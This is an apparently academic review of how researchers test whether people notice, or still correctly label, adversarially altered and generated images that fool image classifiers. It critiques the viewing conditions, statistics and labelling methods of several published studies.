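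Viewing conditions also matter. In *AUV-Fusion* (2025), 100 volunteers saw 50 pairs of product photographs for five seconds each, the researchers' estimate of how long shoppers typically look. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes a stricter set-up for altered portraits. Participants all used the same 27-inch screen in the same room, saw each image for two seconds and then had ten seconds to rate its artefacts from 1 to 5. A quarter of the 100 images were originals. Using the same screen removes display differences, which online studies can't do, but two seconds is a short time to find a faint flaw. Whether a short viewing time is fair depends on who the attacker has to fool, since a shopper may look at a picture for five seconds while someone checking evidence could study it for an hour.

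Participants may also need a way to say that they don't know. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes a "Cannot tell" button in its test of whether people can still recognise what an altered image shows, which is a separate matter from whether they notice the alteration. Without the button, a person who sees nothing in the image would have to guess among ten classes and would be right 10% of the time, which the researchers could mistake for recognition.

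### Recoloured umbrellas and borrowed textures

The best-known preference study is in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019). The paper presents two attacks designed to make large changes to pixel values while keeping the image natural-looking.

The first, cAdv, recolours a photograph. It removes the colour and uses an existing neural network to add colour again, guided by small patches of colour called hints. The attack adjusts the hints and their positions until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. Roads are usually grey, so a blue road looks odd, but an umbrella can be almost any colour. The colouring network's uncertainty is lower for objects with a usual colour, so cAdv takes hints from the original photograph for those regions and makes its larger changes elsewhere.

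The second attack, tAdv, adds texture from another photograph. It works best when that photograph resembles the image being attacked and belongs to the class the attacker wants the classifier to output. Textures from random photographs left visible marks.

For each attack, Bhattad and colleagues used the same 200 altered images. Crowd workers saw an altered and an unaltered image together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. At least ten workers judged each of the 600 pairs per attack, and 598 workers took part. The researchers dropped anyone who finished in under 30 seconds. An attack's score is the share of showings in which workers chose the altered image.

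For comparison, they included BIM, a standard attack that changes pixels in many small steps, and relaxed its norm limit so that its changes would be closer in size to those of their own attack.

| Attack | Average ℓ∞ size | Share choosing the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, small changes | 0.051 | 0.497 |
| BIM, relaxed limit | 0.21 | 0.355 |
| BIM, relaxed further | 0.347 | 0.332 |
| cAdv, three versions | 0.425 to 0.489 | 0.437 to 0.476 |
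| tAdv, four versions | 0.198 to 0.315 | 0.406 to 0.433 |

(One of the paper's tables gives BIM's 0.497 to another attack, but that attack's own score is 0.506, so it makes no practical difference.)

The drop from 0.497 to 0.332 shows that the workers weren't clicking at random, since random clicks would have kept every score near 0.5. It also shows that the size of a change doesn't determine how real an image looks, because the recoloured images contain larger changes than the noisiest BIM images and workers still chose them much more often.

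But 0.332 is surprisingly high for noise that heavy. If workers guessed whenever they couldn't tell which image was fake, they spotted the fake in only about a third of the pairs (1 − 2 × 0.332 ≈ 0.34). The same calculation gives about 5% for the best version of cAdv and 13% for the best version of tAdv. If people miss such heavy noise in two thirds of the pairs, they will also miss many subtler changes in this kind of test.

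One reason may be that the two images in a pair didn't always show the same scene. Bhattad and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but 200 altered images can make 600 different pairs only if each one appears with several partners. The scores for individual classes also suggest this. Workers chose altered pictures of mergansers (a kind of duck) 65% of the time under one version of cAdv, but altered photocopiers only 30% of the time. Other attacks gave similar results for these two classes. If every altered merganser had appeared next to its own original, a preference for ducks would not have affected the scores. With mixed pairs, people partly choose between a duck and a photocopier, which pulls the overall score towards 0.5 whatever the attack did to the images.

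Bhattad and colleagues conclude that workers have "a hard time distinguishing" the images, based on average scores of 0.476 for cAdv and 0.433 for tAdv. Those scores are for the best version of each attack, and the least convincing version of cAdv scored 0.427. Even 0.476 is probably below chance. With 6,000 independent judgments, guessing would rarely move a score more than 0.013 from chance, though the real margin is wider because the same workers and images appear many times. The best recolouring seems to have been hard to spot in three seconds, but the paper goes too far in describing both attacks as "imperceptible".

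### How SCOOTER asks

Fazlija and colleagues ran a separate online study for each of six attacks, with 346 participants in total after screening. Each participant went through three stages.

1. A colour-vision test with five images, in which one mistake meant exclusion. One of the images contained no digit, and many people failed because they never chose "I don't see a digit", which suggests inattention more than colour blindness.
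2. Instructions with examples, followed by six pairs in which they had to pick the modified image. They needed at least five right. Someone who guessed would pass about 11% of the time.
3. The main study, with 106 single images in random order: 50 unaltered photographs, 50 images from one attack and six attention checks. Two failed checks meant exclusion.

Participants rated each image on SCOOTER's scale from −2 to +2, with 0 for "unsure". They had no time limit and spent six to eight seconds per image on average. The screening removed many people, and 74 of the 128 recruited for the first study supplied usable ratings. The exact pass mark seems to matter little. In the cAdv study, adding seven people who had got only four of the six pairs right changed the average rating for altered images from −1.674 to −1.650.

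The photographs came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet pictures. The researchers checked them by hand and removed or cropped those with watermarks, borders or filters, since a participant might reasonably call such a picture modified even without an attack. Attackers had to fool an adversarially trained model, which resists the faint noise of ordinary norm-bounded attacks, so they needed a different kind of alteration.

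Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv, by Hosseini and Poovendran, randomly shifts the whole picture's hue and saturation until the classifier makes a mistake. (SemanticAdv, by Qiu and colleagues, is a different attack that edits attributes of faces.) NCF gives each region colours that regions of that kind have in real scenes, and cAdv, by Bhattad and colleagues, recolours the picture. The other three attacks use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. DiffAttack and ACA alter the compressed code from which such a model produces the picture. AdvPP generates a picture that stays close to the original's content while moving the classifier's prediction towards a wrong label.

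| Attack | Photographs on which it succeeded | Mean, unaltered | Mean, altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14% | 0.921 | −1.063 | 1.984 |
| cAdv | 31% | 0.919 | −1.674 | 2.593 |
| NCF | 92% | 1.029 | −1.687 | 2.716 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | 1.000 | −1.386 | 2.386 |
| AdvPP | 8% | 0.587 | −0.519 | 1.106 |
| ACA | 43% | 0.715 | −1.155 | 1.870 |

People gave the altered images from every attack a negative average rating and the real photographs a positive one. The positive rating was only about +1, "probably real", as one would expect from people who know that half of the images may be fakes.

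The unaltered photographs came from the same set each time, but their average score fell from about 1 to 0.587 when the altered images came from AdvPP. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that subtler alterations made people doubt the unaltered photographs too. Participants also took longer in the AdvPP and ACA studies, just over eight seconds per image instead of about six. Because the score for unaltered photographs can change, the gap between the unaltered and altered averages is more informative than the altered average alone. For example, SemAdv has a higher altered average than ACA, but ACA has the smaller gap.

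Differences in success rate complicate any ranking of the attacks, because participants could rate only altered images that had fooled the classifier. AdvPP succeeded on about 240 photographs, which may well be the ones that needed the least change, whereas NCF succeeded on nearly all the photographs, including those that were harder to attack. A later version of the paper adds a seventh study, of an attack called GA-DMI-FSA that searches for the smallest change to each photograph that will fool the classifier. Its gap was slightly smaller still, at 1.006, but it succeeded on only 108 photographs.

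### Finding no difference is not the same as finding sameness

Many studies of imperceptibility compare ratings for altered and unaltered images, find no significant difference, and conclude that people can't tell them apart. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an ordinary significance test assumes that the two averages are equal and measures how inconsistent the data are with that assumption. A study with five inattentive participants would almost never find a difference, even if the alterations were crude, because its data would be compatible with nearly anything. This gives an attacker who wants a good result an incentive to run a small, careless study.

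SCOOTER therefore uses an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. The researchers fix a tolerance, here 0.2 rating points, and assume that the true gap between real and altered images lies outside it. The data then have to rule that out in both directions, which takes two one-sided tests:

- Could the true gap be −0.2 or lower, so that altered images look *more* real than real ones by at least the tolerance?
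- Could it be +0.2 or higher, so that real images look more real by at least the tolerance?

Only if the data reject both possibilities, each at the 5% level, may the researchers call the ratings equivalent. In practice, this means that the 90% confidence interval for the gap has to fit between −0.2 and +0.2. (SCOOTER computes the gap with a statistical model that allows for each participant having seen a different sample of images.)

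The two kinds of test can disagree. The standard errors below are invented for illustration. The gap in the last row is AdvPP's.

| Gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.28 to 0.38 | No difference found | Sameness not shown |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | No difference found | Sameness shown |
| 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.12 to 0.18 | Difference found | Sameness shown |
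| 1.106 | 0.10 | 0.94 to 1.27 | Difference found | Sameness not shown |

The sloppy study in the first row establishes nothing either way. The study in the third row is so precise that it detects a difference too small to matter.

For AdvPP, the gap is 0.587 − (−0.519) = 1.106, more than five times the tolerance. The data reject the hypothesis that its images look more real than real photographs (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³), but not the hypothesis that the gap is 0.2 or more (p = 1.000). AdvPP therefore fails the test, although it had the smallest gap of the original six.

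Fazlija and colleagues take the failed tests as evidence that people can tell the images apart. Failure alone doesn't show this, since the sloppy study in the first row also fails, but the attacks' p-values do. All six attacks have an upper one-sided p-value of 1.000, so the reverse test, for whether the gap is larger than 0.2, would give a p-value close to zero.

The weakest part of the procedure is probably the tolerance. To choose it, Fazlija and colleagues drew millions of random groups of 50 from the participants in the colour studies and measured how much the average for unaltered photographs varied from group to group. In the SemAdv study, that average ranged from 0.748 to 1.114, or a little under 0.2 either side of the middle. So 0.2 roughly reflects how much the average varies with the choice of raters, not how large a gap would make a moderator suspicious. The choice of tolerance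 hardly matters for these attacks, because they would also fail at 0.5.

*DiffUE* (2026) describes a way to protect photographs with perturbations that make them less useful for training AI models. The researchers asked 56 photographers, digital artists and social media creators to rate how natural the results looked on a five-point scale. Clean images averaged 4.90 and protected ones 4.65, which the paper calls "closely matching". The gap of 0.25 is just over SCOOTER's tolerance on a scale of the same width. Participants found 98.5% of both kinds usable, which may be all that a photographer who wants to protect a portfolio cares about. But usability ratings don't test whether people notice the alteration, because people can accept a change they have noticed.

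### Why did cAdv do so much worse the second time?

In Bhattad and colleagues' study, the best versions of cAdv came within 0.03 of chance, but in SCOOTER, cAdv had the second-largest gap of the six attacks. The settings don't explain the difference, because Fazlija and colleagues followed Bhattad and colleagues' recommendations, including the 50 colour hints.

The tasks differ a great deal. Bhattad and colleagues' workers had three seconds to look at two pictures, while SCOOTER's participants took about six seconds for one. SCOOTER told its participants that images with unnatural colouring count as modified, and gave examples. Participants had to pass a test on these instructions, and a leaderboard rewarded those who got the most images right. Someone who has just learned to look for odd colours will probably catch a recolouring attack more often than someone who only has to say which of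 two pictures looks more real.

The studies also attacked different classifiers. Bhattad and colleagues used cAdv against an ordinary network, and it almost always produced the specific wrong answer they had chosen. SCOOTER used an adversarially trained model, and cAdv succeeded on only 31% of the photographs, even though any wrong answer counted. Such a model tolerates small shifts, so the attack probably has to change colours more before the answer changes. Fazlija and colleagues may have made this harder still by choosing the photographs that the classifier had got right with the most confidence. The results for DiffAttack fit this explanation. When Shaar and colleagues used it against ordinary networks, people judged more than half of its images to be original, while SCOOTER's participants gave it −1.386. This is weak support, since the study by Shaar and colleagues had only eight participants.

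Fazlija and colleagues also suggest that attack papers may print their best-looking results. The bright patches that cAdv leaves are also visible in the original paper's figures, but fainter. Such selection could explain why readers of that paper had a better impression of cAdv than SCOOTER's participants did. It can't explain the score of 0.476, because Bhattad and colleagues say they picked the photographs for their experiments at random, although from only ten classes. SCOOTER's photographs cover almost all of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and more of them may show things with one obvious colour.

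Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Showing Bhattad and colleagues' original images to SCOOTER's participants would separate the effect of the task from that of the images. It would cost little, since Fazlija and colleagues put the price of one full study at about £215.

The reversal also affects comparisons between attacks. Bhattad and colleagues dismissed Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift as easy to spot and left it out of their preference study. In SCOOTER, the colour shift had a clearly smaller gap than their own cAdv. The comparison isn't quite fair because the colour shift succeeded on far fewer photographs, but an attack's designers are probably not the best people to judge by eye how it compares with other attacks.

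### What the SCOOTER ratings leave open

SCOOTER's participants were looking for fakes, and half of the images they saw were fake. Their ratings therefore apply to settings where someone's job is to check images, and they probably overstate what people notice in daily life, such as when scrolling through holiday photographs.

The results also come from one classifier and one collection of photographs. An attack on a weaker classifier might succeed with changes that people miss, as they apparently missed the small BIM changes. Participants used their own screens, were mostly young (the median age was 29) and came from South Africa more often than in comparable studies. Fazlija and colleagues found that grouping the ratings by age, sex or time of day did not overturn the result for any attack. AdvPP's average of −0.519 could mean that people were unsure about most of its images, or that they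 confidently accepted some and rejected others. The second would be enough for an attacker who needs only one picture to get through. The researchers also tried automated quality measures and the AI model GPT-4o on the same images, and neither reliably matched the human ratings.

Participants rated how real each image looked but did not say what it showed. SCOOTER's definition of an adversarial example requires people to give the altered image the same label as the original, but the six studies never tested this. The omission is probably harmless for a shift in hue, since people would still recognize a lizard in the wrong shade of green. That is harder to assume for ACA, which, according to Fazlija and colleagues, produces entirely new images that "only vaguely resemble their original" and often show the main object abstractly. Some of the images that fooled the classifier may no longer show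 the labeled object, and readers can't identify them from the realness ratings.

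## Do people still see the same digit or the same gender?

SCOOTER's participants rated how real an image looked without saying what it showed. Song and colleagues generated digits and faces that fooled a classifier, then asked crowd workers to choose a class for each one. Depending on the experiment, the majority picked the intended class for 84% to 92% of the images, but for only about half of the generated 1s. Later studies report figures from 70% to 100%. Much of that spread probably comes from how the researchers selected the images and what they asked about them.

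### Searching a generator for mistakes

Song and colleagues generate images from scratch with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. In the version they use, the generator also takes a class y as input and is trained to produce images that an auxiliary classifier recognises as that class. With y = 3, each new z should give a different handwritten 3.

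Suppose an attacker wants a 3 that the classifier under attack reads as a 5.

1. Draw a random starting point z⁰ and ask the generator for a 3.
2. Work out which small change to z would make the classifier more confident in "5", and make that change.
3. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 500 depending on the experiment.
4. If the classifier now answers "5", keep the image. Otherwise start again from a new z⁰.

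The search minimises a sum of three terms, L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂:

- L₀ = −log f(5 | image) is small when the classifier is confident in the wrong answer.
- L₁ penalises every number in z that has moved more than a small distance from z⁰. Without it, the search might always end at the same image.
- L₂ = −log c(3 | image) is small when the auxiliary classifier c is confident that the image shows a 3.

L₂ is the only term that checks whether the picture still shows a 3. Song and colleagues set its weight, λ₂, to 100 for house numbers and faces but to 0 in every MNIST experiment. For the MNIST digits, they relied on the generator to draw the requested digit and on L₁ to keep z near its starting point. A variant of the attack also adds noise to the finished image, up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets.

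### Five votes per image

Five workers labelled each image, and the majority vote became the human label. Workers saw ten images on a page, with a button for every class and an "N/A" button for images that didn't look legitimate or belonged to no class. To test this procedure, Song and colleagues had workers label ordinary MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes were correct. Careless labelling can therefore explain very few of the failures on generated digits. Song and colleagues report no such test for house numbers or faces.

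The first experiment attacked two certified defences, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. When no pixel changes by more than 0.1, the first guarantees that attacks succeed on at most 35% of images, and the second on at most 5.8%. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each digit to attack each defence. The classifier got every image wrong by design, so the success rate is the percentage of images that people gave the intended label.

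| Intended digit | Raghunathan and colleagues' defence | Kolter and Wong's defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 48.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| 6 | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| 7 | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| 9 | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| All | 86.6% | 88.8% |

These results show that a classifier can be provably safe against small changes to given images and still misclassify thousands of digits that people read easily. Song and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the guarantees, which cover only such changes.

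The attack does much worse on 1s than the overall rates suggest. The 1s account for almost four in ten failures, and without them the rates would be 90.8% and 92.3%. Nearly every image works for an attacker who needs an 8, but about half fail for one who needs a 1.

The second experiment attacked adversarially trained models, with 100 images for each combination of intended class and wrong answer.

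| Dataset | Norm-bounded attack | Generated images | Generated images with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (gender) | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the norm-bounded attacks could cause any wrong answer, while the generated images had to cause a specific one. Digits have 90 combinations of true and target class and gender has two, so the figures for digits are based on about 9,000 images and those for faces on about 200. The drop from 91.1% to 86.7% on CelebA could easily be chance, but the rise on SVHN is too large for that. Perhaps the noise helps fool the classifier on SVHN, so z can stay closer to a starting point that gave a good digit.

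A majority of five workers can be only three to two. Song and colleagues report that all five agreed on "more than 40%-50%" of the images, depending on the dataset. Roughly half of these images would not have counted under the unanimity rule that Brown and colleagues proposed for their contest. However, when Song and colleagues tested an ordinary network of a different design on the MNIST images that a majority of workers had accepted, it classified 92.7% of them as the intended digit.

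### When the generator is the one that failed

If the generator is asked for a 3 and the classifier labels the image a 5, the classifier may be wrong, or the generator may have drawn a 5. An attacker who keeps only the images on which the two disagree will collect both kinds of error, and many of these images can be the generator's mistakes even if it rarely makes them.

Suppose a generator draws 10,000 digits and gets 1% of them wrong. The classifier reads those 100 as people would and misreads 0.5% of the other 9,900, which is about 50. There are then 150 disagreements, and in 100 of them the classifier was right. More generally, if the generator fails at a rate g and the classifier misreads good images at a rate c, and both are small, then the classifier is at fault in roughly

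c / (c + g)

of the disagreements. In the example this is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third, although 99% of the generator's digits are fine.

*Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) reports that a classifier gave the intended label to 99.5% of the ordinary outputs of a diffusion model trained on MNIST, which is a typical rate. This is a good result for the generator, but a search for classifier errors would keep the other 0.5%. Without human labels, we can't tell whether the generator drew the wrong digit or the classifier misread the right one.

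An attack raises c because it searches for images that the classifier gets wrong. It may also raise g by pushing z towards values for which the generator produces bad images. In *AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) use the term "flipped-label" for images that show the attacker's target class instead of the requested one, and note that an attack's success rate doesn't reveal them.

Song and colleagues give a theoretical argument that the classifier is usually the one at fault. A generator turns a short list of numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. They consider a linear function with m inputs and n outputs whose weights are random, independent and no larger than K. If every input changes by at most ε, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the average change in the outputs is at most

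4εK √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n) + εKm.

With 100 numbers in z, 784 pixels, ten classes and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 112εK for the generator and 1,612εK for the classifier. A small change to z should therefore leave the picture much the same, while a small change to the picture can change the classifier's scores a lot.

The argument is suggestive at best. Song and colleagues describe its assumptions as strong, since trained networks are neither linear nor random. The two results are also upper limits, and a higher limit for the classifier doesn't show that its scores move more. The argument covers only the effect of changing z, so it leaves out digits that the generator had already drawn badly at z⁰. Their own data include an exception: against Raghunathan and colleagues' defence, people rejected 51.7% of the intended 1s, so for that digit the generator failed slightly more often than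 the classifier. The formula predicts this if the classifier hardly ever misreads a proper 1, because c is then tiny and even a small g is larger.

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, measured the effect more directly. They retrained the generator to produce images that fool one particular classifier, instead of searching for a good z, and found that this goal conflicts with realism. When they trained a generator from scratch on both goals, the adjustments that made images more deceptive came to point almost opposite to those that made them more realistic. When fooling the classifier dominated, nearly every image succeeded, but the images became so unrealistic that their labels might have changed. They therefore trained for realism first, then added the goal of fooling the classifier in only about one step in ten.

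Dunn and colleagues attacked the defence by Kolter and Wong and asked workers to label the digits that fooled it. People saw the intended digit in 80% of them. For comparison, the researchers also ran the generator before retraining, with no attack, and collected the few digits on which it disagreed with the classifier. People saw the intended digit in only 66% of those.

Poor labelling probably doesn't explain so many rejections. Workers had to give specified answers to prove that they had read the instructions, and this check excluded about 10% of the work. Almost nobody failed on the test images with known labels.

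When the same attack targeted an ordinary classifier, 90% of the images kept their intended label instead of 80%. The formula again predicts the direction of this change, because a classifier that is easier to fool has a higher c, so the generator causes a smaller fraction of the disagreements. Human labels become more important as classifiers improve, because more of the apparent errors will be badly drawn images. Dunn and colleagues mention an earlier attack on digits whose success rate fell from 8.34% to 0.83% once its designers kept only the digits that people could probably read.

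One approach is to have people label each image before and after the attack. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) did this with generated ImageNet pictures in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*. They kept a picture only if the classifier gave it the intended class, then altered the generator's internal values until the classifier changed its answer. Five judges voted on whether the unaltered picture showed the intended class. If the majority said yes, the judges who had accepted it voted on the altered version.

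In a typical run, the judges saw about 192 unaltered pictures and rejected about 53, or 28%, even though the generator's and classifier's labels for these pictures matched. Researchers who labelled only the altered versions would have attributed many of these rejections to the attack. Judging the unaltered pictures as well separates those that never showed the right class from those that stopped showing it after the attack, although judges who have accepted an unaltered picture may be generous towards its altered version.

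### Readable digits that still look generated

Song and colleagues also paired each of their artificial digits with a random real one and asked workers which was synthetic, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they used PGD, a standard norm-bounded attack that changes pixels in many small steps. They raised its limit, ε, until it fooled the certified defences about as often as their own images did, which took 0.31 for one defence and 0.2 for the other.

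| Defence attacked | Generated digits spotted | PGD digits spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues' | 76.8% | 92.9% |
| Kolter and Wong's | 78.2% | 87.6% |

If workers guessed whenever they saw nothing odd, a score of 76.8% means that they recognised about 54% of the generated digits as artificial (2 × 0.768 − 1), against 86% of the noisy ones. The generated digits were less conspicuous than heavy noise, but still often noticeable. In the same kind of test, judges picked out 76% of the images from Dunn and colleagues' retrained generator. Most of these images keep their class, but people can often tell that they aren't genuine.

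### Fifty images without a failure

Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, start from a real image instead. One network compresses it into a short code, a second network produces a slightly different code, and a decoder turns that code back into an image that should fool the classifier while staying within a fixed distance of the original. Ten people then answered three yes-or-no questions:

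- Are the adversarial examples semantically sound?
- Are the original images similar to them, in appearance or meaning?
- Do the adversarial images contain any visible cue that supports the wrong label?

The study used 50 images from each dataset, with five of each digit for MNIST and 25 of each gender for CelebA. On MNIST and CelebA, the attack scored 100% on all three questions, which covered soundness, similarity and the absence of misleading cues. On SVHN, it scored 95%, 97% and 100% respectively. Some SVHN images, including some originals, were too blurry to judge.

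Dia and colleagues also had people assess MNIST digits produced by three other attacks: the search by Song and colleagues, PGD, and a method by Zhao and colleagues that searches near the code of a real image.

| Attack on MNIST | Sound | Similar to the original | No cue for the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dia and colleagues' own | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Search near a real image's code | 97.8% | 89.7% | 94.6% |
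| Search by Song and colleagues | 85.9% | 79.3% | 71.8% |
| PGD | 76.7% | 66.8% | 42.7% |

The question about cues is a good one, and none of the other labelling studies asked it. If an altered 3 has gained a stroke that makes it look like an 8, the classifier's "8" is at least understandable, even if most people still call the image a 3. But participants in this study didn't have to name the digit. A person who knows that an image is supposed to be a 3 may well call it "sound" even when five people who didn't know, choosing among ten digits, would have disagreed about it. The question about similarity is also unfair to Song and colleagues, whose digits have no original to resemble, as Dia and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

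A score of 100% on 50 images also leaves room for a fair number of failures. If the attack really fails on a fraction p of images, the chance of seeing no failure in 50 is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058,

so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 6%. Having ten people look at the same images doesn't lower this limit much, because their agreement about one 3 says little about the next 3. To bring the limit down to 1%, the researchers would have needed about 300 images without a failure.

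Fifty images without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 11%, the rate Song and colleagues had against the defence by Kolter and Wong, provided the questions in the two studies were equally strict. But they are too few to draw conclusions about individual digits. With five images per digit, the same calculation gives a limit of 45%, so an attack that ruined 40% of 1s could have passed this test.

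### Scenes and everyday objects

Digits are easy to label, but photographs of rooms have many more details that an attacker can change without affecting the class. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, used a generator with separate controls for style (such as the camera's viewpoint, the furniture and the colours) and for random fine detail, which they call noise. They generated a picture and then adjusted one set of controls until the classifier misclassified it.

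Three workers labelled each of 4,800 altered pictures, which covered ten kinds of scene as well as cars and cats. The majority vote matched the intended class for 98.7% of the pictures with altered style and 99.7% of those with altered noise. This corresponds to about 31 and 7 failures in 2,400 pictures each. Some of the restyled pictures had become unrecognisable, and workers misread others. (*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the same study with the same figures, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation.)

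These rates are much higher than those for digits, and the attack's realism is probably not the only reason. A bedroom with a different bed is still a bedroom. The attack also stops as soon as the classifier is wrong, usually after two to fifteen steps. The scene classifier was an ordinary one, correct on only 87.7% of unaltered test images, so c was high and the generator would have caused few of the disagreements. The result shows that people usually still recognise a scene after an attack on a weak classifier, but fooling a robust classifier might well require larger changes.

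*Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) compared altered and generated images in one study. Its method, ScoreAG, steers a diffusion model towards images that the classifier gets wrong, starting from an existing photograph or from noise. Sixty people labelled 200 small images, 50 from each of four groups, as one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes or "Other / I don't know". They saw the attack images before the unaltered ones, so they couldn't rely on their memory of an original photograph.

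| Images | Classifier correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Photographs altered by the attack | 2% | 94% |
| Generated without an attack | 94% | 94% |
| Generated by the attack | 0% | 70% |

The altered photographs kept their label in 47 of 50 cases, even though their average ℓ2 distance from the originals was 0.68, above the customary limit of 0.5 for this dataset. The researchers know that an existing photograph showed the right class before they altered it, so any loss must come from the alteration.

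Kollovieh and colleagues generated images with weak steering and kept only those that the classifier got wrong, so the drop from 94% to 70% combines the effects of steering and selection. The study can't separate the two because the classifier got only three unsteered images wrong, too few to measure the effect of selection alone.

They describe 70% as good preservation because random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The 94% for ordinary generated images is a fairer comparison, and by that standard the attack reduces preservation considerably. With 50 images per group, the 95% confidence intervals are wide but don't overlap, at about 55% to 82% with the attack and 83% to 99% without it.

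Dai and colleagues say that their attack, which also uses a diffusion model, produces hardly any flipped labels, partly because it spreads the change over many small steps. ScoreAG also works in many steps, but people still didn't see the intended class in 15 of its 50 generated images. Dai and colleagues use a different method and other datasets, so their attack may do better, but people still need to label the images even when they come from a modern generator.

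### What does it mean to preserve "gender"?

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, including one for gender. The workers who judged Song and colleagues' generated faces could choose only "female", "male" or "N/A". The 91.1% of faces that kept their "gender" are those for which most workers picked the intended word for how the face looked. The figure doesn't measure gender identity, and because the faces are generated, there is no real person whose gender they could misrepresent.

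Guessing raises the gender score more than the digit score, because a random guess between two classes is right half the time. If workers recognised the intended gender in some faces and guessed on the rest, a score of 91.1% would mean they recognised it in about 82% of faces. The same correction hardly changes the 85.2% for digits, which have ten classes. Gender therefore wasn't necessarily easier to preserve than a digit, despite its higher score.

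Sorting faces into two categories can also miss gradual change, because a face can become much more masculine before most people stop calling it female. All five workers agreed on a label for only about 55% of the CelebA images, and the rest received at least one "N/A" or a vote for the other gender. Some of that disagreement would probably occur with unaltered faces too, but Song and colleagues give no figures for them.

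Poursaeed and colleagues saw such changes in their own attack on a gender classifier. Some women's faces became more masculine, and some men lost their beards. These cases most need human labels, because the attack switches the classifier's label between "male" and "female". If viewers also see a woman in a face that started as a man's, the classifier has made no mistake. But the paper's labelling study covered only scenes, cars and cats, so no one counted how often viewers saw a different gender.

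Dia and colleagues asked people whether the altered faces were sound and similar to the originals, but not which gender they appeared to have. Two faces can be very similar even if most people would call one male and the other female. A better test would have people rate the apparent gender of both the original and the altered face on a scale from clearly female to clearly male. This would also reveal shifts too small to change the label.

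## If the class survives, do the other attributes survive too?

Most labelling studies ask people about one property of each image, such as the digit or the apparent gender, but people can see many more in a face. Suppose a classifier sorts faces by apparent gender, and an attacker alters a photograph of Anna, a woman of about 30 with brown hair. If people label only apparent gender, every altered photograph in this table gets the same label as the original.

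| What the altered photograph shows | Gender | Identity | Hair colour | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna with blonde hair | kept | kept | changed | kept |
| Anna at 70, with grey hair | kept | kept, if people recognise her | changed | changed |
| Another brown-haired woman of 30 | kept | changed | kept | kept |

The test checks only that people see the same gender in x′ as in x, i.e. O_gender(x′) = O_gender(x). Song and colleagues ran this kind of test on generated faces. A test of identity would cover more, because people who still recognise Anna will usually also see a woman, but it would miss the new hair colour.

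An attack that preserves each attribute in most images may preserve all of them together in far fewer. Suppose an attack preserves each of CelebA's 40 labelled attributes in 98% of images. If the failures are independent, only 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45% of images keep all 40. The share could be as high as 98% if every failure falls on the same 2% of images, or as low as 20% (1 − 40 × 0.02) if no image has more than one failure.

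If one attribute of a face changes, others probably change too, since it is hard to change one alone. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) describes edits that make a generated face older or younger. The same step changes several attributes of a child's face but few of an adult's. The paper counts an attack as successful if the new face "shares facial attributes" with the original person "to some extent" and a recognition program no longer matches the two. But a face that shares only some of the original's attributes may look like a different person to human viewers too, in which case the program is right not to match them.

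Some attributes also matter more to identity than others. *AnonymousNet* (2019), which describes a way to disguise faces in photos, reports that age and gender distinguish a person more than cheekbone height does. This is intuitive, but the paper leaves a user study of it to future work.

### Does an object stay the same in another colour?

Some attacks deliberately change an attribute on the assumption that it is irrelevant to the class. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) does this with colour. SCOOTER's participants mostly rated images made with this colour shift as modified. The paper requires the classifier's answer to change while Ω(x′) = Ω(x), where Ω is "the human vision system". No recoloured image can literally meet this condition, because people see the new colour. The condition makes sense only if Ω returns the object's name without its colour.

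The attack describes every pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). It then works as follows:

1. Pick a random shift in hue and apply it to every pixel.
2. Pick a random shift in saturation and apply that to every pixel too, starting near zero and allowing larger shifts with each attempt.
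3. Leave the value unchanged.
4. Stop if the classifier gives a different answer. Otherwise try again, up to 1,000 times.

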